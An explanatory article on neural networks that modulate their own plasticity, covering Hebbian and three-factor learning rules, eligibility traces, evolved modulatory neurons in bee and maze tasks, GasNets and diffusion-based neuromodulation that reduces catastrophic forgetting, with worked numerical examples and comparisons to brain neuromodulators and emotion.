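# Neural networks that control their own plasticity: neuromodulated learning and the comparison with emotion

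## Plasticity, neuromodulators and self-generated signals

An artificial neural network is a set of simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly the sending unit's activity affects the receiving unit. A unit multiplies each incoming activity by its connection's weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a squashing function, often the hyperbolic tangent, which keeps the output between −1 and 1. The network's response to an input depends almost entirely on its weights. In most systems, an optimiser adjusts the weights during training, and they stay fixed once the system is in use.

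Some neural networks keep changing their weights while they run. They are called plastic, after the plasticity of synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, which strengthen or weaken with experience. Some plastic networks also compute a number that determines when their connections change, how much and in which direction. The idea comes from neuromodulators, brain chemicals such as dopamine that act on many synapses at once. Researchers were evolving small networks of this kind by 2008. *Backpropamine* (Miconi, Rawal and colleagues, 2020) trained larger ones by gradient descent, the standard method of modern machine learning. *AutoHebb* (Levine, van Dijk and Kay, 2026) used a small, separate network to compute the controlling number.

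### Hebbian plasticity and why it runs away

Most plastic networks build on the psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 proposal that a connection should grow stronger when the two units it joins are active together. In its simplest form, Hebbian plasticity changes the strength of a connection in proportion to the product of the two units' activities.

Δw = η × sending activity × receiving activity

Here Δw is the change in the weight, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. *Born to Learn* (Soltoggio, Stanley and Risi, 2017), a review of evolved plastic networks, classes this as a local rule because it uses only quantities present at the connection itself. The rule needs no correct answer and no error signal sent back through the network. The weight changes only when both neurons are active. *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* (Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues,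 2018) explains that, in the biological version, the synapse does not change when signals arrive at a resting cell or when an excited cell receives no signal.

The rule is unstable because a stronger connection makes the receiving unit respond more, which increases the product of the two units' activities and strengthens the connection again. Zenke and Gerstner (2017), in *Hebbian plasticity requires compensatory processes on multiple timescales*, compare this to the shriek of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. Suppose a sending unit has a constant activity of 1, the receiving unit's output equals the weight, and the learning rate is 0.1. A weight of 1 grows to 1.1, then 1.21, and passes 100 before the fiftieth step. A squashing function could cap the output near 1, but the weight would still grow by about 0.1 at every step.

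Modellers therefore add a restraint on weight growth. The classic Oja's rule subtracts a term that grows with the square of the output, so that in the toy case the change becomes 0.1 × (w − w³) and growth stops at a weight of 1. Miconi and colleagues use a cruder hard limit that keeps the plastic part of each connection between −1 and 1, and found that it worked as well as or better than the subtler methods on their tasks. Levine and colleagues multiply the plastic part by a decay factor at each update. Any such restraint has to act quickly. Zenke and Gerstner point out that the best-studied stabilising process in living neurons takes hours to days, while their simulations of a spiking network needed one that works within seconds to minutes. They allow that the figure could be off by a factor of five or ten, which still leaves a wide gap. In an artificial network, the designer can mostly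 avoid this problem by applying the limit at every step.

Even with a limit on the size of the weights, the plain Hebbian rule changes a connection whenever the neurons it links are active together, whether or not the change is useful. Soltoggio and colleagues also note that plasticity that never switches off can cause catastrophic forgetting, the rapid loss of earlier learning when a network learns something new. A modulatory signal is meant to address these problems.

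### The three-factor rule

The remedy is one more term in the product:

change = learning rate × modulatory signal × sending activity × receiving activity

The modulatory signal, usually written M(t) or m, is a single number that can change over time. It acts as a third factor alongside the two activities, so researchers call this a three-factor rule. Gerstner and colleagues trace the idea to the 1960s and the name to a 1985 paper.

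Suppose a connection has a plastic weight of 0.20, the sending unit has an activity of 0.8, the receiving unit has an activity of 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.1. The Hebbian part of the product is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.04. Multiplying this by the modulatory signal determines how the plastic weight changes.

| Modulatory signal | Change | New plastic weight |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +0.04 | 0.24 |
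| 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| −1 | −0.04 | 0.16 |

The association is the same in all three rows. A positive signal strengthens it, a zero signal leaves it unchanged and a negative signal weakens it. The size of the signal determines how much it changes, so a signal of 0.5 would add 0.02.

A positive signal pushes a weight in the direction of whatever correlation is present between the two units, so it can make the weight smaller. This happens because units that use the hyperbolic tangent can have negative activities. If the receiving unit's activity were −0.5, a signal of +1 would lower the weight from 0.20 to 0.16, because the two units' activities would have opposite signs. Where the plastic weights also decay, they change even when the signal is zero. With a decay factor of 0.9, the weight of 0.20 would fall to 0.18 without any learning.

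A single broadcast signal can change thousands of connections by different amounts, because each connection multiplies the signal by the activities of the two units it joins. If the sending unit is silent, the connection does not change, however large the signal is. Much of the rule's appeal to neuroscientists and engineers is that a global signal can produce changes specific to each connection.

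Arithmetically, M(t) is close to a learning rate. In the simpler of their two designs, Miconi and colleagues replace the learning rate η with M(t). M(t) differs from an ordinary learning rate in that it can be negative and is computed by the network itself. The formula allows M(t) to be negative, but it does not guarantee that the network computes M(t). Li, Milling and colleagues (2026), in *Position Paper*, a proposal to build artificial counterparts of neurotransmitters, observe that M(t) may be learnt or designed by hand. A designer could also write out all its values in advance, which would make it an externally scheduled hyperparameter without changing the equation.

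A self-generated signal is one that the network computes from its own activity, possibly together with outside feedback. In AutoHebb, for example, the environment supplies a 1 after each correct response and a 0 after each incorrect one. A small control network combines that digit with the activity of the main network's last layer to produce m. The feedback comes from outside, but the system converts it into a learning signal internally, so the same "correct" can lead to a large change on one trial and hardly any on another.

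### Late rewards and eligibility traces

The three-factor rule as given has a timing problem. Nerve impulses last milliseconds, an action takes a second or so, and its reward may come later. By then the activity that led to the reward is over, so the signal would multiply the units' current activity instead.

An eligibility trace solves this by splitting learning into two stages. Joint activity at a connection first leaves a fading record there without changing the weight. If a modulatory signal arrives before the record has faded, the weight changes according to how much of the record remains. If no signal arrives in time, the weight stays the same. Gerstner and colleagues describe the trace as a flag for a candidate change.

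The flag should last about a second in their example, a baby who reaches for a bottle and gets hold of it on the third attempt. If it lasted much less, nothing would be left to reinforce when the milk arrives. If it lasted much longer, the two failed attempts would get nearly as much credit as the successful one. Theorists had settled on roughly 0.2 to 2 seconds before anyone had measured the duration. In 2014, Yagishita and colleagues tested it in neurons of the nucleus accumbens, a reward-related region deep in the forebrain. They paired input and output activity ten times in about a second and triggered dopamine release at different moments. The synapses grew when dopamine came during the pairing or up to a second afterwards. Dopamine two seconds too early, or four seconds after the pairing, had no effect.

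The window in which a neuromodulator can act varies between brain regions. In slices of cortex, pairing the firing of two neurons could still strengthen the synapse between them if noradrenaline followed within five seconds. In the hippocampus, dopamine worked after delays of up to a minute, though Gerstner and colleagues suspect that this result reflects the slower process of memory consolidation. In an artificial network, the length of the window is a free parameter that meta-training can set.

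### Learning within an episode and between episodes

Meta-training belongs to a second, slower kind of learning. The networks discussed here live through many episodes, each a simulated lifetime in which the network meets a new version of a task. A connection typically has two parts:

total weight = fixed weight + (plasticity coefficient × plastic weight)

The plastic weight starts each episode at zero and changes by the three-factor rule as the network runs, while the fixed weight and the coefficient stay constant. The coefficient scales the plastic weight's contribution to the connection. A coefficient of zero keeps the connection fixed regardless of the modulatory signal, and a negative coefficient reverses the plastic weight's effect.

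Between episodes, the plastic weights are reset to zero, and an outer process adjusts everything that stayed constant during the episode, including the weights that produce the modulatory signal. That process may be evolution, in which the designer scores a population of networks on how well they did over their lifetimes, keeps the better ones and varies them at random. It may also be gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each constant would have altered the score and adjusts them all accordingly. Evolution requires little of the network, but Miconi and colleagues note that it had so far produced modulated networks with only hundreds of connections. It can still find ways of learning. Soltoggio and colleagues describe a 1990 experiment in which Chalmers evolved learning rules from scratch, and a fifth of the runs arrived at the delta rule, an error-correcting formula that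 engineers had devised thirty years earlier.

If food were always in the same place, the outer process could encode its location in the fixed weights, and the network would not have to learn it. When the location changes from one lifetime to the next, a stored location is no use, and the network does better with a good method of learning where the food is. Meta-training therefore tends to produce a network that can learn, provided the task changes enough.

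A network can improve during an episode without changing its weights. A recurrent network feeds its units' activity back into itself, so it can carry information in that activity alone. Soltoggio and colleagues cite a 2003 comparison in which recurrent networks with and without plasticity did about equally well at a foraging task. Improvement during an episode is therefore weak evidence that plastic weights caused it, and even weaker evidence that the modulatory signal did. The convincing experiments remove either the plasticity or the modulatory signal and measure how much performance drops.

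These systems are also only partly independent. Nobody sets the signal within an episode, but the designer chooses the tasks and the score, and over many episodes the outer process shapes the machinery that generates the signal to raise that score. The designer has therefore, in effect, specified what the signal is for.

### Neuromodulators in the brain

Nerve cells send most of their moment-to-moment signals through fast transmitters such as glutamate, which excites the receiving cell, and GABA, which inhibits it. Guarino, Carannante and colleagues (2025) contrast these with neuromodulators in *A unified model library maps how neuromodulation reshapes the excitability landscape*. Particular groups of neurons, whose fibres spread diffusely through the nervous system, release neuromodulators. Neuromodulators usually have longer-lasting effects than the fast transmitters, and they alter how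 a cell responds to those transmitters.

Li and colleagues assign a different role to each of the four best-known neuromodulators. In their account, dopamine reinforces actions that turn out better than expected, noradrenaline raises alertness by making signals stand out from background noise, acetylcholine directs attention towards incoming stimuli, and serotonin damps excessive responses. This account is adequate as an introduction, but the effects in real tissue are more complicated. In the cortical experiments that Gerstner and colleagues review, noradrenaline was necessary for strengthening synapses and serotonin for weakening them, while dopamine promoted strengthening in frontal cortex but had no effect in visual cortex.

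Dopamine became the usual model for a modulatory signal because of a 1997 finding by Schultz, Dayan and Montague. They reported that 55 to 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons they recorded in monkeys fired more at an unexpected reward, fired less when an expected reward failed to come, and did not change their firing when a reward came as predicted. This pattern matches a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected, and it provides the positive, negative and zero values that a three-factor rule can use. Later work added causal evidence. An animal that has learned that a light predicts food ordinarily learns nothing about a tone added to the light, because the food is no surprise. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes how Steinberg and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons in rats in this situation,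 and the rats did learn about the added cue.

Later research has challenged the equation of dopamine with reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine release while rats learned, without any reward, that one neutral cue followed another. They found that dopamine release also tracked errors in predicting those cues. Dopamine neurons that project to different regions also behave differently, and Dudhabhate and Costa think the field is probably moving to a new paradigm. Network designers have borrowed the outline of the 1997 account, a signed number sent to many synapses, which is simpler than the biology now appears to be.

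Neuromodulators alter processing as well as plasticity. Guarino and colleagues fitted a standard neuron model to 30 published voltage recordings, covering seven types of neuron and five neuromodulators. They found two kinds of effect. A neuromodulator either switched a cell to a different firing pattern or scaled the existing one up or down. The sample is small, and they had to read the traces off printed figures, but it is not disputed that neuromodulators alter processing. According to the review *Research progress on the role of the locus coeruleus in cognitive function*, noradrenaline changes how steeply neurons respond to their input and also takes part in the lasting strengthening and weakening of synapses. Most artificial versions of neuromodulation include only the effect on learning.

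### The question about emotion

Li and colleagues list emotion regulation among the functions of neurotransmitters. They contrast brain chemistry, which responds to the state of the animal, with the "predetermined algorithmic schedules" that adjust learning in ordinary networks. Emotional modulation here means the influence of an emotional state on learning, memory, attention and action across much of a system at once. A signal that a network generates for itself partly resembles this if it reaches many connections and can promote or reverse learning. But the signal may be a single number that acts on one layer and changes only the size of weight updates, in which case it might be better described as a variable learning rate. The question is whether such a signal is closer to emotional modulation than a learning rate set from outside is, and in which respects.

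That depends on details in which the systems differ a good deal. Five facts about each of them bear on it:

1. Who computes the signal? It may come from the network that acts, from a separate control network or from a formula that the designer wrote.
2. What does it respond to? Candidates include reward, error, novelty and the network's own expectations. The history of dopamine is a warning against reading the answer off the signal's name.
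3. How many connections does it reach? One value may govern every plastic weight, or separate values may go to separate units or regions.
4. How long does it last? A signal that the network computes afresh on every trial can leave a weight change that persists for the rest of the episode. That differs from a signal which itself persists and colours a whole run of trials, as a mood would.
5. What does it change? Most of the signals act on plastic weights alone. A few also alter the activity of the units, and with it what the network does before it has learned anything.

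## Evolved networks with modulatory neurons

Researchers evolved networks that produced a modulatory signal before anyone trained one by gradient descent. Much of the early work used a simulated bee. In *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments*, by Niv, Joel and colleagues (2002), the bee flew over a field of blue and yellow squares representing flowers. In each generation, every flower of one colour held 0.7 microlitres of nectar, while a fifth of the flowers of the other colour held 1 microlitre and the rest held none. Each bee lived for 100 landings, and the two colours swapped contents at some point in the middle of its life, so an inborn colour preference could not work for its whole life.

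The bee's brain was a single output neuron that received the colours in view and the nectar collected. Niv and colleagues fixed this layout and let evolution choose which connections existed, their starting weights and the learning rule. The rule had a general form:

Δw = η × (A × sending × receiving + B × sending + C × receiving + D)

A scales the Hebbian term, which is the product of the two units' activities. B and C allow changes that depend on only one unit's activity, and D adds a constant regardless of activity. Other genes could make learning at one group of inputs depend on activity in another group.

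Five of the ten evolutionary runs produced bees that learned. In all five, the colour connections changed only when the bee landed and the nectar input switched on, which made that input a very simple on/off modulatory signal. The output neuron signalled whether the flower was better or worse than expected, because its activity on landing equalled the nectar received minus the weight for that colour. Suppose the weight is 0.3 and the flower yields 0.7, so the output is 0.4. The colour input is −1 because the colour has just vanished from view, and the evolved value of A averaged −1.3. The Hebbian term is then −1.3 × −1 × 0.4, or 0.52, so the weight rises towards the reward, whereas an empty flower would have lowered it.

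The bees also avoided risk. When both colours gave the same average amount of nectar, they preferred the one that gave it reliably, even if they had evolved in a world where both colours were reliable. Niv and colleagues traced this to fast learning. With a learning rate near 0.8, one empty flower reduced a bee's expectation for that colour almost to zero, and the bee then rarely returned to correct it. The learning rule needs no state of caution to produce this behaviour, even though an observer might call the bee cautious. Comparisons with emotion that rest on behaviour should take this into account.

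### Two kinds of neuron

Niv and colleagues decided in advance where a gate on learning could go. In 2007 and 2008, a group at Birmingham and the Swiss institute EPFL let evolution decide this too. Soltoggio, Bullinaria and colleagues present the fuller version of their model in *Evolutionary Advantages of Neuromodulated Plasticity in Dynamic, Reward-based Scenarios* (2008). Their networks contain standard neurons, which excite or inhibit other neurons, and modulatory neurons, which affect only learning.

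Every neuron adds up its inputs from the two kinds separately. The standard total determines its output. The modulatory total, m, determines how fast the connections entering it from standard neurons and from the network's inputs change:

Δw = tanh(m/2) × η × (A × sending × receiving + B × sending + C × receiving + D)

The part after tanh(m/2) is the same rule as the bee's, and the whole network uses one set of evolved coefficients. If m is 2, the connections change at 0.76 of the full rate, and an m of −2 reverses the direction of the change. If no modulatory neuron connects to a neuron, its m is always 0 and its incoming connections are fixed for life. For other neurons, the activity of the modulatory neurons determines when the incoming connections change.

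The network computes the modulatory signal in the same circuit that chooses its actions. The signal reaches only the neurons that the modulatory neuron connects to, so two neurons in the same network can receive quite different values. This makes it more targeted than the diffuse release of dopamine that inspired it.

The genome was a table of connection weights plus the five numbers of the learning rule. Evolution began with one neuron of each type and random connections. Mutations altered the weights and could insert, duplicate or delete a neuron, and an inserted neuron was equally likely to be standard or modulatory. The score did not reward a network for having modulatory neurons, so they could spread only by chance or because networks that had them collected more reward.

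### The bee with a free design

Soltoggio, Dürr and colleagues applied an earlier version of the model to the bee task in *Evolving Neuromodulatory Topologies for Reinforcement Learning-like Problems* (2007). The bee made 300 flights in its lifetime, through three reward schemes, and the better colour changed about halfway through each. In the hardest scheme, both colours were empty a quarter of the time, so a single empty flower was little evidence of which colour was better.

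Of 50 runs with modulatory neurons, 45 produced bees that learned. Another 40 runs had no modulation, half with fixed weights and half with every connection plastic all the time. Only two of those crossed the threshold for learning, both with fixed weights, and neither succeeded on the hardest scheme. The successful modulated networks were tiny, averaging 1.11 modulatory and 1.13 standard neurons.

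Soltoggio and colleagues recorded the modulatory signal in one of these networks during flight. It stayed low while the bee was in the air, rose to its maximum at landing and dropped to zero when the bee saw the grey ground outside the field, where there was never any nectar. The connection weights help to explain this pattern. The landing input excited the modulatory neuron with a weight of 1.95, while the reward input had a weight of only −0.3. The reward input acted far more strongly on the output neuron, with a weight of −14.66. So the modulatory signal mostly marked when there was something to learn, and the output neuron's activity carried most of the information about how good the flower had been.

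Later work by the same researcher undercut the 45-to-2 comparison. In his doctoral thesis, *Evolutionary and Computational Advantages of Neuromodulated Plasticity* (2008), Soltoggio evolved plastic networks without modulation on the bee task and on a simple maze. He tried seven versions of the learning rule, each with some of its terms removed, in 30 runs apiece. At least one version performed optimally on every problem, including the bee task with all its reward schemes. The optimal networks averaged one to two neurons and three to six connections. Soltoggio concluded that modulation on such tasks was "useful, although not essential".

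The two sets of experiments encoded networks differently and used different search settings. Unmodulated plastic networks can evidently solve the task, so the unmodulated bees probably failed in 2007 because such networks were hard to evolve with the encoding and settings used then.

### Mazes with moving rewards

The 2008 maze experiments were a harder test. An agent starts at the foot of a T-shaped corridor, goes to the junction, turns left or right, collects the reward at that end and returns home. One end holds a reward of 1.0 and the other 0.2. The penalty is 0.3 for failing to get home and 0.4 for crashing into a wall. The large reward moves after 50 trips, give or take 15, so the agent has to change behavior that has worked well until then.

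The network's only inputs are signals for a turning point, the end of the maze, the home position and the size of the reward, plus a constant input. One output steers the agent, which turns left if the output is below −1/3, turns right if it is above 1/3, and goes straight otherwise.

A life in the single maze lasts 100 trips, and the best possible average score is 98.8. Even the best agent falls 1.2 short of 100 because it can only find the reward by trying an end. Its first guess is wrong half the time, which loses 0.4 on average, and it loses another 0.8 on the trip when it discovers that the reward has moved. The double maze adds a second junction to each arm, which gives four ends, so the agent must remember a sequence of two turns and the matching way home. Lives there last 200 trips, and the best possible average is 195.2.

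Soltoggio and colleagues compared three kinds of network, with 50 evolutionary runs for each kind in each maze. In the first kind, they held modulatory activity at 0, which kept the connections fixed. In the second, they held it at 1, so every connection changed continually. The third kind could evolve working modulatory neurons. The researchers then tested the best network from each run over 100 new lives.

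| Network | Single maze | Double maze |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Far below the plastic networks | Far below the plastic networks |
| Plastic, constant signal | Slightly below the modulated networks | Considerably below the modulated networks |
| Plastic, evolved signal | Best by a small margin | Close to the maximum of 195.2 |

The good agents tried the maze ends until they found the large reward, returned to it on every trip, and explored again when it moved. Changing the population size, mutation rate and other settings changed the size of the gaps but not the order. In his thesis, Soltoggio argues that the advantage of modulation grows with task complexity. The maze results fit this claim, though two mazes are weak evidence of a trend.

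The comparison also has a weakness, because the plastic networks without modulation differed from the modulated ones in two ways: their signal never varied, and it applied to every connection. A modulated network could keep part of itself fixed by sending no signal to that part. Some of its advantage may therefore come from limiting which connections learn, and the rest from controlling when they learn. A control group with a constant signal to selected neurons would have separated these two effects.

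The researchers ran two further tests of whether the modulatory neurons were doing anything. Counting them couldn't settle the question, because they outnumbered standard neurons even in runs where their effect was disabled. So the researchers continued evolution for another thousand generations in which mutations could delete neurons but not add them. The modulatory neurons disappeared completely in runs where modulation had no effect, while about two per network survived in runs where it worked.

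Soltoggio and colleagues then switched off modulation in successful modulated networks. The agents still walked straight along corridors and turned at junctions, and they crashed no more often than before. But most could turn in only one direction, and none could learn where the large reward was. They generally did worse than agents whose networks had evolved without modulation. Soltoggio and colleagues took this to mean that the modulated networks had worked differently from the start, rather than adding modulation to ordinary plasticity, and that evolution reached this way of working more easily.

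One of the networks that solved the double maze shows how different it could be. It had two modulatory neurons, one standard neuron and an output neuron. Its evolved coefficients were A = 0, B = 0, C = −0.38 and D = 0, with a learning rate of −94.6. Multiplied out, the rule becomes:

Δw = tanh(m/2) × 36 × receiving

The weight changes don't depend on the sending neuron's activity, so this network does not use Hebbian plasticity. Every plastic connection into a given neuron changes by the same amount. The changes are also large: with a receiving activity of 0.5 and tanh(m/2) at 0.5, each weight moves by 9, in a network whose weights evolved within a range of −10 to 10. Learning here seems abrupt, rather than a gradual strengthening of associations.

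### What evolution has to find

In their later survey of the field, *Born to Learn*, Soltoggio and colleagues point out that modulation is useful only after evolution has found which inputs, or combinations of inputs, should trigger the signal and which neurons should receive it.

The researchers examined 225 successful bee networks. All of them used the reward input somewhere, and 220 used the landing input. In about three-quarters, landing excited the modulatory and standard neurons while reward inhibited them. Much the same inputs were available in every run, and the networks usually evolved to respond to landing, which happens just when learning is worthwhile. If the modulatory neuron had been connected only to the colour inputs, the network would have kept changing its weights during flight, with no new information about the flowers.

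Choosing which neurons a modulatory signal should reach gets harder as networks grow. A signal that reaches too few neurons leaves useful connections fixed, and one that reaches too many can disturb behaviour that already works, such as walking straight down a corridor. Dürr, Mattiussi and colleagues encountered this problem when they moved to a more realistic robot task in *Evolvability of Neuromodulated Learning for Robots* (2008). Modulation still helped, but evolution needed a mechanism that let modulatory connections target particular modules of the network. Later researchers, including Ellefsen and colleagues (2015) and Velez and Clune (2017), used targeted modulation to counter catastrophic forgetting.

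Other results in the survey mostly favour modulation. Silva and colleagues simulated robots foraging for items that changed in food value and sometimes became poisonous. Learning evolved faster when modulation was available. Arnold and colleagues found an advantage even in tasks without reward. Yoder and Yaeger found that modulation could improve foraging or make it worse in Polyworld, an artificial-life simulation where creatures compete for food.

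### Limits of the method

Evolving a learner takes a lot of computation because each candidate has to live out its life before it can be scored. In the double maze, each run put 1,000 networks through 1,000 generations, and every evaluation took four lives of 200 trips. A single run therefore required 800 million trips, even though the networks in the thesis were limited to 16 nodes and would have only a few hundred connections if fully connected.

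Selecting networks by the reward they collect can also steer the search away from networks that learn. In a T-maze, a network that always turns left collects the large reward about half the time. A network with a rudimentary ability to learn may do worse, because it explores clumsily and forgets what it finds, so selection removes it before the ability can improve. Soltoggio and colleagues describe experiments in which Risi and colleagues met this problem and got better results by selecting networks for new behavior instead of reward.

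A more basic doubt is whether the mazes test a general ability to learn. The reward can only be in one of two or four places, and the networks encounter all of them during evolution. According to the survey, evolution may instead produce a switch between a few ready-made behaviours, and the network with the enormous weight changes is at least consistent with that. The bee did somewhat better, although it only had to choose between two colours. Soltoggio and colleagues tested one on a fourth reward scheme that it had never encountered during evolution, and it still learned which colour gave the higher reward, whether a full flower held 0.8 microlitres or 0.3.

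In the 2008 maze experiments, the genome held a separate number for every connection, so a larger network needed a longer genome. Risi and Stanley (2012), in *A Unified Approach To Evolving Plasticity And Neural Geometry*, relaxed this limit on size by evolving a small function that generates the connections. Each neuron has a position in space, and the function takes the positions of two neurons and returns the properties of the connection between them. A short genome can then describe a large network with repeating patterns. According to the survey, the method can produce plastic networks with thousands of connections. It also lets each connection, rather than each neuron, be standard or modulatory, so one neuron can excite some of its targets and control learning in others. Risi and Stanley demonstrated the method on another maze.

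## Diffusing modulation in a two-season foraging task

In the evolved maze networks, a modulatory neuron affected only the neurons it connected to, and each connection had to evolve separately. A chemical that spreads through tissue can reach every neuron near its source without any wiring. Velez and Clune (2017), in *Diffusion-based neuromodulation can eliminate catastrophic forgetting in simple neural networks*, simulated such a chemical in small evolved networks, which then learned what to eat in winter without forgetting what they had learned in summer. Modulation clearly prevented catastrophic forgetting in this task, although Velez and Clune designed much of the solution themselves.

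### Volume transmission

At a synapse, one neuron releases a transmitter into a gap tens of nanometres wide, and the receiving cell responds within about a millisecond. Özçete, Banerjee and Kaeser (2024), in *Mechanisms of neuromodulatory volume transmission*, contrast this with volume transmission, in which a released chemical can act on any cell within range that has the right receptors, even if the two cells share no synapse. Dopamine, noradrenaline and serotonin work mainly this way. The review *Navigating Central Oxytocin Transport* links the wide reach of volume transmission to mood and arousal.

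A single release of a neuromodulator can act over only a short distance. Özçete and colleagues estimate that dopamine leaves its container in the axon at a concentration of hundreds of millimolar and drops to the nanomolar range, around a hundred million times lower, within a few milliseconds and a few micrometres. Transporter proteins then take the remainder back into dopamine neurons. Neuropeptides, small protein-like messengers, can travel tens to hundreds of micrometres, according to *Chemical multiplexing in the nervous system*. Modellers sometimes replace the gradual decline in concentration with a fixed cutoff distance. The simulation of rat cortex in *Quantitative anatomy and biophysical modeling of ascending neuromodulatory systems* leaves out any effect of acetylcholine more than 5 micrometres from its release site and any effect of dopamine beyond 2 micrometres.

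Researchers disagree about how precisely dopamine targets particular neurons. Özçete and colleagues cite a finding that only about 1 per cent of the swellings along dopamine axons form synaptic contacts, and conclude that dopamine signalling does not rely on synapses. *Synapse-like specializations at dopamine release sites orchestrate efficient and precise neuromodulatory signaling* (Bulumulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about a third of the swellings imaged individually in cultured neurons released dopamine. The swellings that released it lay directly against other neurons, and the axons favoured neurons with dopamine receptors. If this holds in the living brain, a signal that affects all neurons in a region equally is a better model of some other neuromodulators than of dopamine.

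### GasNets

Husbands, Smith and colleagues introduced GasNets, artificial neural networks in which chemical signals diffuse locally, in *Better Living Through Chemistry* (1998). Nitric oxide, a gas that some neurons produce and that passes through cell membranes, inspired the design. *Volume Signalling in Real and Robot Nervous Systems*, a later overview by the same group, notes that earlier systems had used chemical signals that acted everywhere at once. As far as the group knew, nobody had modelled local spread before GasNets.

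Each node in a GasNet has a position on a plane, and some nodes can emit one of two simulated gases. A node starts emitting when its own activity, or the concentration of a gas around it, passes a threshold. The gas thins out with distance from the node and stops at a radius set by evolution. It also builds up and decays over time, so its effect can outlast the activity that triggered it.

The gas leaves the connection weights alone and changes how strongly a node responds to its input:

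output = tanh(k × total input + bias)

One gas raises k and the other lowers it. If the total input is 0.5 and the bias is zero, the output is 0.12 when k is 0.25, 0.96 when k is 4, and −0.96 when k is −4. A GasNet can therefore reverse a node's response without learning.

Husbands and colleagues evolved GasNets to steer a robot towards a white triangle and away from a rectangle. The lighting varied wildly, and the robot saw only a few pixels of its camera image. They tried two ways of encoding the connections, and ran each ten times with the gases active and ten times with their effects switched off. With gas, the robots became reliable after an average of 1,305 generations under one encoding and 970 under the other. Without gas, the averages were 3,305 and 5,340. The 5,340 average is an underestimate, because four of the ten runs had not succeeded when the researchers stopped them at 10,000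 generations.

Evolution determined which GasNet nodes emitted gas and where they were located, and the network's own activity triggered the emission. A GasNet therefore generated its own signal, unlike Velez and Clune's network, but only Velez and Clune's signal controlled learning.

### The two-season problem

Velez and Clune adapted their task from the one in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills without Forgetting Old Skills* (Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, 2015), which was designed to provoke forgetting. A simulated animal meets four foods in summer and four others in winter, and half of each set is poisonous. It sees each of the season's foods once a day and decides whether to eat it. A season lasts five days, and a lifetime lasts three years, or six seasons. The poisonous foods differ from one lifetime to the next but stay the same within each, so an animal that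 remembers last summer can start the next one without eating any poison.

Ellefsen and colleagues suspected that networks forget because learning in both seasons uses the same connections. They expected less forgetting in modular networks, which consist of clusters with few links between them. To encourage modules, they made evolution favour networks with fewer connections. All the networks in the main experiment could evolve modulatory neurons wired to their targets, as in the mazes. The table gives median scores. A perfect score is 1, and an animal that eats everything or nothing scores 0.5.

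| Condition | With a connection cost | Without a connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Normal lifetime | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Modulated weights randomised at every change of season | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| No modulatory neurons | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Randomising the weights stopped the networks from remembering anything from one season to the next. The score of the networks without a connection cost rose from 0.78 to 0.91, probably because what they had learned in one season no longer interfered with the next. The networks with a connection cost scored slightly lower, so memory had been helping them somewhat.

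Modularity may not be the whole explanation. The connection cost also cut the median number of connections from 82 to 35.5, and Ellefsen and colleagues accept that having fewer connections could itself reduce forgetting. Velez and Clune add that these networks never developed separate modules for summer and winter, so the experiment had not tested the central idea. The networks without modulatory neurons did badly in both columns, so evolution did not find a good unmodulated learner under these settings. The bee experiments suggest that other settings might have produced one.

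### A network laid out in space

Velez and Clune made the two seasons share their foods. Each food is a code of three digits, each either −1 or 1, which gives eight foods. In each season one digit decides whether a food is nutritious, and a coin toss settles which value of that digit is the good one. The same food can be nutritious in summer and poisonous in winter. The animal's score is:

0.5 + (nutritious items eaten − poisonous items eaten) / all items presented

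The network has five layers, with 5, 12, 8, 6 and 2 nodes. Three inputs receive the food code. The other two receive feedback, one in summer and the other in winter. Feedback is 1 if the animal has just eaten something nutritious, −1 if it has eaten poison and 0 if it has eaten nothing. The feedback input for the other season stays at 0. The left output determines whether the animal eats in summer, and the right output determines whether it eats in winter.

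Every node has a position, and Velez and Clune placed two point sources of a simulated chemical on opposite sides of the network, at coordinates (−3, 2) and (3, 2). The left source takes the value of the summer feedback, and the right source takes that of the winter feedback. Connections change by the three-factor rule, with a learning rate of 0.002.

The modulatory signal m depends on how far the receiving node is from each source. With the constants in Velez and Clune's equations multiplied out, a source's influence at distance d is:

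g(d) = 0.108 × e^(−2d²) if d is 1.5 or less, and 0 beyond that

This is a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, curve with its tail cut off. The node adds the influence of the two sources, each multiplied by its feedback, and passes the sum through a steep squashing function:

m = tanh(16 × (summer feedback × g(distance to summer source) + winter feedback × g(distance to winter source)))

Suppose it is summer and the animal has just eaten something nutritious, so the summer feedback is 1 and the winter feedback is 0. For a node 0.5 units from the summer source, e^(−0.5) is 0.607, so g is 0.0655. Multiplying g by 16 gives 1.05, and the hyperbolic tangent of that gives m, which is 0.78. At a distance of 1.0, g falls to 0.0146 and m to 0.23.

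| Distance from the active source | m after nutritious food | m after poison |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | −0.78 |
| 1.0 | 0.23 | −0.23 |
| 1.5 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| More than 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

The signal fades mostly well before the cut-off distance, so the cut-off removes little. It is strong near a source, weak one unit away and absent from most of the space between the two sources.

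The weight changes are small. For a node 0.5 units from the source, one food item can change an incoming weight by at most 0.0016, and a whole season of 40 items by about 0.06. But the nodes use the same steep function for their own outputs, so a total input of 0.06 produces about three-quarters of the maximum output. Small weight changes can therefore change what the animal eats.

Velez and Clune made the chemical fill its region instantly when feedback arrives and disappear when the feedback returns to 0, rather than simulating its movement over time. Only the weight changes persist. The signal does not build up over a run of bad meals, so it has no counterpart to a lasting mood.

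### What the networks remembered

Velez and Clune compared four treatments: networks with the two diffusing sources and networks with wired modulatory neurons, each with and without a connection cost. They ran evolution 50 times for each treatment, with 400 networks over 20,000 generations. They took the best network from each run and ran it through 80 new environments, then switched learning off and tested what it had retained.

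| Median result | Diffusing sources | Wired modulatory neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Seasons that ended with both rules known, out of 400 | 395 without a connection cost, 381 with one | 84 with or without a connection cost |
| Associations retained from the previous season | 91.8% | 29.6% |
| Score with learning switched off | 1 | 0.75 |

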